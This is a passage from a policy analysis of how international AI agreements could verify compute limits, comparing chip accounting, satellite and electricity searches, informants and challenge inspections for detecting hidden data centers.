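| 1.5-fold | 6,667 | 2,963 | 1,317 |
| 2-fold | 5,000 | 1,250 | 313 |
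| 3-fold | 3,333 | 370 | 41 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10 | Less than 1 |

Rahman assumes the slowest rate under a treaty that restricts research. Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, accounts that could rule out 10,000 hidden H100e in the first year would have to rule out as few as 370 after three years to give the same protection.

Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the computing behind models of similar ability from different years. It finds reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of around tenfold, but warns that the method is quite unreliable because there are few models to compare.

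A secret project with a few hundred chips may gain less from new training methods than the headline rates of progress imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and they learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Developers also enlarged their runs about fourfold a year, so some of what looked like steady progress in methods may have come from the growing size of the runs.

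Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required computing 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could suddenly make the accounts too inaccurate to rely on, and inspectors might not hear of it if a secret project made it.

*The Closing Window* points out that as training a dangerous model takes less computing, the limit on training has to fall, which affects declared chips too. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing would probably become unworkable, which would make even an accurate count of data-center chips pointless.

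### Whether a small share of the world's computing is enough

Defenders of chip accounting can reply that a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would not help its owner much. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a hidden cluster has 1/k of the computing of the largest declared one and the same training methods. Better methods make up for its smaller size after

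years = ln k ÷ ln r

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e has about one-eleventh of the capacity of Colossus 2. If the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls threefold a year, the hidden cluster could, in 2.2 years, train a model as good as Colossus 2 can train today. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need 4.3 years. If the computing needed falls 1.5-fold a year instead, the delays would be 5.9 and 11.6 years.

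If declared projects keep advancing, the hidden project is still behind when it reaches the level they had earlier. *Plan A* relies on this, because the United States and China would keep building data centers and raise the permitted level of AI together, at least until the mid-2030s. If an agreement freezes declared projects instead, the hidden project overtakes them once the delay is over. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the delay would be very short, because 10,000 H100s could perform 30 times the permitted 10^24 operations in 90 days.

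The reply also depends on how much a secret project can learn from everyone else. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use 38 percent of total progress if developers had to publish all their research, compared with 7 percent if developers guarded their methods as closely as possible. The group prefers publication despite the greater danger from hidden chips, because published research would help outsiders check that AI systems are safe.

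Even on these favorable assumptions, the post gives a chance of around 20 percent that a secret project overtakes the parties to the agreement or comes close enough to force them to act. Its estimate for a breakdown of the agreement is higher, at about 50 percent in the first ten years. Both numbers are personal judgments, but a 20 percent chance is too high to dismiss a 0.5 percent gap in the accounts as harmless.

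Building more declared data centers reduces a hidden cluster's share of world computing but makes the cluster harder to rule out. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 200 million H100e, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e falls from 0.05 to 0.005 percent of the total, and the accounts have to be ten times more accurate to rule it out.

### False alarms

Chip accounting has the same problem as accounting at a plutonium plant. If inspectors tolerate only small discrepancies, they will constantly accuse honest states, but if they tolerate large ones, a state can divert chips without being caught.

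Suppose inspectors compare records with counts once a month in both the United States and China, which makes 24 comparisons a year. Chips in transit, unreported failures and typing errors give each comparison a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips. The inspectors raise an alarm whenever the count falls short of the records by more than their tolerance.

| Tolerance (chips) | False alarms if nobody cheats | Chance of an alarm in the month a state diverts 10,000 chips |
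|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Almost 4 a year | 84 percent |
| 10,000 | About 1 every 2 years | 50 percent |
| 15,000 | About 1 every 31 years | 16 percent |

Four false alarms a year might be tolerable if each led to a routine check. Most cases would end when the owner produced the chip or the missing shipment arrived. But some chips will never turn up, for instance because a fire destroyed them, and a government that already suspects the other side may not believe the explanation.

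A state that planned to cheat could also keep bad records on purpose. If it tripled the standard error to 15,000, inspectors who wanted no more than one false alarm every two years would have to raise their tolerance to 30,000. An agreement would therefore need penalties for bad record-keeping, even when no chips are missing.

Even with a tolerance of zero, inspectors would still miss the 100,000 H100e of unlisted opening stock in the error budget.

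### Three inspections or seven

Governments can use statistics to work out how many false alarms and missed violations to expect at each tolerance, but not to decide which combination to accept. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website about defense policy, illustrates this with the negotiations for a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also give them a chance to spy.

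The two governments chose their figures, three inspections and seven, according to how much doubt they would accept and how much access they would allow. No seismologist had calculated that three were enough or that seven were necessary. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that needed inspections.

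Governments would face a similar choice over chips. Inspectors need ten times as many random checks to reliably detect 1,000 missing chips as to detect 10,000, and some of those checks would be in buildings where companies and armed forces also do permitted work. *War on the Rocks* warns that inspectors could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing and where its bottlenecks are. If negotiators restrict what inspectors may see, they leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

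The article considers an agreement that only requires each side to declare large training runs in advance. Under it, a government might accept the risk of a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e, because it would still have warning of the other side's largest projects. A government that believed one prohibited model could cause human extinction would presumably accept much less doubt, even if the chip accounts were the same.

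Negotiators could also repeat the compromise of 1963 and prohibit only what they can verify. A limit of 10^27 operations would be far easier to check than one of 10^24, because a violator would need a thousand times as many chips to break it in the same time. But if 10^25 operations turned out to be enough to train a dangerous model, both sides could build one without violating the agreement.

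## What a search for undeclared data centers can find

Chip accounting can get the total wrong regardless of how many buildings a state keeps the chips in, whereas a search can miss any number of sites below a certain size. In the error budget, accounts with tight checks could miss 112,000 H100e. A search that finds every site of 10,000 H100e or more could miss the same number if a state divided them among 23 buildings.

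Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring declared chips than on searching for hidden computing. Six would use satellite images and five would protect whistleblowers, but the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no measure for finding hidden computing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by whether they need little or no access, the suspected state's approval, or special rules for hardware. A state with a secret data center can withhold its approval, so the methods that need little or no access matter most in a search.

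### Satellite images

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the best sign to look for from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign becomes weaker at smaller sites.

| Computing at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building this small |
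| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | The same as at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | The same type as on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building stands out. A site of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive exterior.

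The search relies on heat, so its limit is about 10 MW of power, and the number of chips that fit below it depends on their efficiency. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that new chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. After three years at that rate, 10 MW would be enough for about 41,000 H100e. Chips that a state has already hidden don't become more efficient, but the newer they are when an agreement starts, the more computing fits below the limit.

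The evidence for the limit comes largely from one test. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that searches satellite images for data centers, detected every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state hiding clusters of 5,000 H100s, and each cluster would need about 6 MW, so we can't tell from Clymer's test whether his program would find them.

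The perfect score above 10 MW is stronger evidence the more large sites Clymer tested, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't give that number. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e is based on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

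Finding a data center in a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards security information age requires integrated approach* describes commercial satellite images that each cover 16 by 16 kilometers and show a car as one or two pixels. Covering China once would take about 37,500 of these images, and a building of 2,000 square meters would fill less than one part in 100,000 of a single image. Software needs labeled examples to learn from, and one of the laboratory's researchers says that images are plentiful but extremely hard to label.

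False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than missed sites. If software examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

Satellite images are more useful once analysts know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two known sites, Khazna's data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The images contradicted some of what the companies had announced. Analysts can therefore use images to check a declaration about a particular site, even if images can't show that every site has been declared.

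Epoch AI's survey of the largest AI data centers is the most thorough public search so far. Its analysts collected candidate sites from public sources and confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. By November 2025, the surveyed sites held an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

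Epoch AI had looked only for large sites and was still expanding its survey, so the low figure does not show that owners were hiding the other 85 percent. A government with access to company files could find far more. But the analysts also used information that the owners of a secret project would not disclose. They inferred that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at one site from turbines that appeared to be connected, the small amount of construction around them, and a tweet by Elon Musk about the site.

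Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle. But the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse to allow flights over its territory.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas a data center draws a high and nearly constant load around the clock. A utility could search its records for this pattern, but many other customers would also match it.

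A search for data centers above 10 MW would have a manageable number of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that size, with 70 percent confidence. The true number was probably higher, because the data omitted many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The industry has also grown since then. Inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone.

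There are somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers at 1 MW, which is enough power for about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Visiting each one once a year would take between about 25 and almost 580 visits a week. At 0.1 MW, a data center is one of millions of ordinary business electricity customers.

Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, but other states worry most about data centers hidden by a government, and the utility may answer to that government. A state can also generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see electricity records as a complement to images, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. The combination should work well against a private company, which can disguise its building but not its utility's records, although a government may be able to disguise both.

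According to Koopmanschap and Barten, intercepting communications adds little because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the data center. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

### Records of purchases

Images and electricity records become less useful as sites get smaller, while the usefulness of purchase records depends more on how open the buyer is. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) names individual Chinese customers for AI chips and describes what they wanted the chips for. It lists a contract from Minzu University of China for a facial-recognition server and smart classrooms, and a project at another university for remote control of a container terminal. No satellite could have found a single server in a university building. An armed force that bought 10,000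 chips through a secret budget might leave no comparable purchase records.

Even a complete record of purchases shows who owns the chips, but not necessarily where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller facilities leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

Searching sales records is already a form of accounting. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find most existing chips in data centers too large to hide and to trace the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Its estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of the chips therefore depends as much on the quality of the records as on how well inspectors can search.

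### Informants and intelligence agencies

People who build or run a secret data center know where it is, however small it is. If n people know, and each has an independent chance p of reporting it at some point, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who know | If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 percent | 2 percent |
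| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, and point out that they have strong precedent. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear. The table leaves room for this disagreement because nobody has measured p for a project like this. A government would choose loyal people and threaten to punish anyone who talked, so p could be much lower than in an ordinary company.

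Splitting a cluster among many buildings makes it harder to see from above, but probably increases the number of people who know about it. Twenty sites with fifteen workers each would involve 300 people. But if workers know only about their own site, a report from one worker would expose a twentieth of the project.

Inspectors could also interview people who have not come forward, such as engineers at declared data centers, and look for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews would be most useful if inspectors could choose whom to question and keep each person's answers from their government.

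Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and break into computer networks without the other state's consent. But their findings are hard for third parties to verify. An agency may know the address of a secret data center and be unable to prove it without exposing its source.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap and flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. But it warns that security services may use AI to anticipate where intelligence officers will operate, which would make human sources harder to recruit and meet.

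Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think any one of those three could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully. The rules they have in mind apply to thousands of AI chips used for several months, so a cluster of 5,000 chips could break them while drawing less than 10 MW. Inspecting a suspect site also depends on other evidence, since somebody has to suspect the site first.

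The ranking is reasonable, but it places methods of unknown reliability above satellite imagery, whose limits researchers have begun to measure. For a 50 MW site, a satellite image may be better evidence than a lack of reports from the people who work there.

### What a state could hide from all these methods

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most data centers of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody were deliberately hiding them, but that smaller ones would be much harder to find. If a state were hiding data centers, they think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call this range very uncertain because they did not study concealment in depth.

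Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal it. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which could make a site look different, but powerful air-cooled chips may remain available. They also expect that a state could easily disguise any difference. They would rely on finding data centers only when the adversary is weaker, such as a company regulated by its own government.

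Neither group tested its view of concealment, so they disagree mostly about how competent a government would be. The only upper bound Koopmanschap and Barten give for the largest hidden cluster is a rough one from chip accounting, the million or so chips they expect to remain without a known owner.

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting computing a year before an agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing in total without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". This 80 percent interval, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both governments are competent. If the world's stock were 20 million H100e, the range would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. The post says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

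The median secret project in that analysis has 1.5 million H100e because the AI Futures Project assumes a much larger world stock by the time an agreement starts. If 1.5 million is about 0.5 percent of that stock, the total is around 300 million H100e. With a stock that large, a search with a fixed limit of 10 MW per site would have to cover many more possible sites.

### What only a search can tell

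Despite these limits, a search can find chips that accounting cannot, because a search doesn't depend on records. An inspector inside a building can see 5,000 unregistered chips whether they came from an old purchase, a smuggler or an uninspected fab.

A search that finds nothing is also some evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a hidden cluster of old chips, and that a search would find such a cluster half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the cluster exists falls to

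(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 percent

If the chip accounts balance, the government's estimate of the chance that a hidden cluster of old chips exists stays at 20 percent, because the accounts would balance either way. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence against a small cluster, which is harder to find. If the search had only a 10 percent chance of finding the cluster, failing to find it would lower the estimate from 20 to about 18 percent.

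### Broad-area and cued search

A broad-area search may leave inspectors with hundreds of suspicious buildings. Suppose it leaves 1,000, one of which holds the hidden chips, and the agreement allows seven inspections a year, the number the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 0.7 percent chance each year of visiting the right building. If a lead narrows the list to 50 buildings, the chance rises to 14 percent. If an informant narrows it to five, inspectors can visit them all within a year.

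A discrepancy in the chip accounts gives inspectors a lead, because they know how many chips are missing, which model they are, who last held them, and in what period they disappeared. Inspectors can question the last holder's staff, ask shipping companies for their records, and compare images of nearby buildings from before and after the disappearance. They can also use the number of chips to estimate how much electricity a hidden site would need. A single site running 50,000 missing H100s would need about 50 MW.

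A discrepancy in the chip count doesn't show where the missing chips are. Almost a year after Megaspeed's shortfall became public, reporters still could not establish where the hardware was. A tip from an informant usually comes with an address but may not reveal how many other sites there are. Inspectors who know that 50,000 chips are missing will know to keep looking after they find 45,000, but with only the tip, they might stop at the first building.

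Chip accounting also makes discoveries easier to interpret. Most data centers that a broad-area search finds will be legitimate facilities that do work other than AI. If inspectors enter one and see AI chips, they can look up the chips' identifiers in the registry. Any chip that is unregistered or registered at another address is a violation. Without a registry, the owner could claim to have declared the chips elsewhere or to be waiting for paperwork.

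### Challenge inspections

Once inspectors have an address, they need permission to enter. States that accept challenge inspections give that permission in advance for short-notice visits to undeclared sites. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections.

A state that has agreed to inspections can still refuse one, as North Korea did when the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. It can also delay inspectors at the gate while it removes the chips. The cooling and power equipment would be harder to remove, but ordinary data centers have it too, so an empty server hall would look suspicious without proving that it had held AI chips.

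A party that asks for an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site, which could endanger an informant, and a visit that finds nothing makes its next request harder to justify. Without restrictions on requests, a government could use inspections to look inside its rival's military buildings, but limiting the number of requests or letting a council reject them gives a violator a better chance of avoiding inspection.

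Some protections would reduce these problems. Inspectors could agree to look only for AI chips and their supporting equipment, and let the state cover unrelated documents and machines. A committee could examine secret evidence before a visit without passing it to the accused state. But a classified military computer room may contain AI chips for permitted reasons, and then inspectors need enough access to tell what the chips are. War on the Rocks points out that data centers "once identified" could have to produce logs of how they have been used, but a challenge inspection has to identify them first.

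### Whether anyone has to find the missing chips

Inspectors might not need to find missing chips if the agreement made losing them a violation. Under such a rule, a state that could not show inspectors 50,000 registered chips within a fixed period would be in breach. Inspectors would only have to prove that the chips existed and that the state had been responsible for them.

There is a precedent for treating a failure to cooperate this way. Baker and colleagues note that a state with something to hide may refuse to take part in verification. They suggest that other states could presume a violation from the refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation. An unexplained discrepancy differs somewhat from a refusal because an honest state may not know what happened to its chips either, so the rule would need to tolerate honest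 errors. If a monthly comparison has a standard error of 5,000 chips, as in the earlier example, a shortfall of 5,000 is routine, but one of 50,000 is ten standard errors from zero.

Treating an unexplained shortfall as a breach would also weaken the defense that the AI Futures Project expects a violator to use. In the project's estimate, China succeeds if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation. Under this rule, the shortfall itself would be a violation, so the United States wouldn't need a photograph of the secret data center.

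But the state could keep running the chips despite a penalty. At 40 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 14 hours. They would need about six days for 10^25 and 19 months for 10^27. If the state had three months to explain a discrepancy, it could break the 10^24 limit many times before it was formally in breach. Under a limit of 10^27, other governments would still have more than a year after the deadline to respond.

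Whether the chips have to be found therefore depends on the agreement's purpose. If each side mainly wants to stop the other from gaining an advantage, it can respond to a discrepancy by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. If one prohibited model could cause a catastrophe, neither response helps much, and somebody has to find the chips in time to prevent it.

The rule has no effect on chips that were never recorded, because nobody knows to ask the state to produce them.

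### Three cases

The table compares what each method would contribute in three cases, assuming that the state spreads its hidden chips among sites of 5,000 chips each. In the first, the state removes 50,000 registered H100s from a data center and hides them. In the second, it never declared 50,000 H100s that it bought before the agreement. In the third, a known fab refuses inspection, and inspectors lose track of its chips within the country.

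| Case | Does accounting notice? | Does a broad-area search notice? | What could locate the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 registered chips diverted | Yes, at the next count or random check | Probably not | Cued search from the last known holder |
| 50,000 old chips never declared | Only if a seller's records reveal them | Perhaps, if an informant talks or an image stands out | Search alone |
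| Output of an uninspected fab | It shows that production figures are missing, but not how many chips there are | It can see the fab, and perhaps a few of the data centers | Search, with shipping and memory records as leads |

In the first case, accounting is much better than satellite imagery for detecting that chips are missing. With 20 million chips in the registry, about 1,200 random checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing 50,000. A satellite could do as well only if the state put all 50,000 into one building, which would need about 50 MW. Inspectors would still have to find the chips by following leads from the last holder, and they might fail.

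In the second case, the accounts can help only at the beginning, when inspectors compare the opening declaration with sellers' files. If that comparison misses the chips, only a search can reveal them. Suppose that a search has a 5 percent chance of finding each of the ten sites in a given year. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

The chance of finding at least one site within five years would be about 92 percent if each site had a 5 percent chance of being found each year, independent of other sites and years. The chances may not be independent, since a state that has hidden one site well has probably hidden the others in the same way. The 5 percent is also an assumption, and at 1 percent the five-year chance would be about 39 percent.

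In the third case, if the agreement requires inspection of every fab, everyone knows about the violation from the start but not how large it is. The two published figures for Huawei's output in 2025 were roughly 200,000 and 800,000 processors, and estimates of an uninspected fab's output could span a similar range. At 5,000 processors a site, the state would need between 40 and 160 sites to hold them.

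If a search has a 5 percent chance of finding each site in the first year, it has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one, even if there are only 40. But on average it would find two of the 40, leaving 190,000 processors in the other 38. None of the processors would have registered identifiers, so inspectors could not use the ones they found to work out how many were left. They could calculate an upper limit from the amount of memory the fab's customers had imported, as long as the country did not make its own memory.
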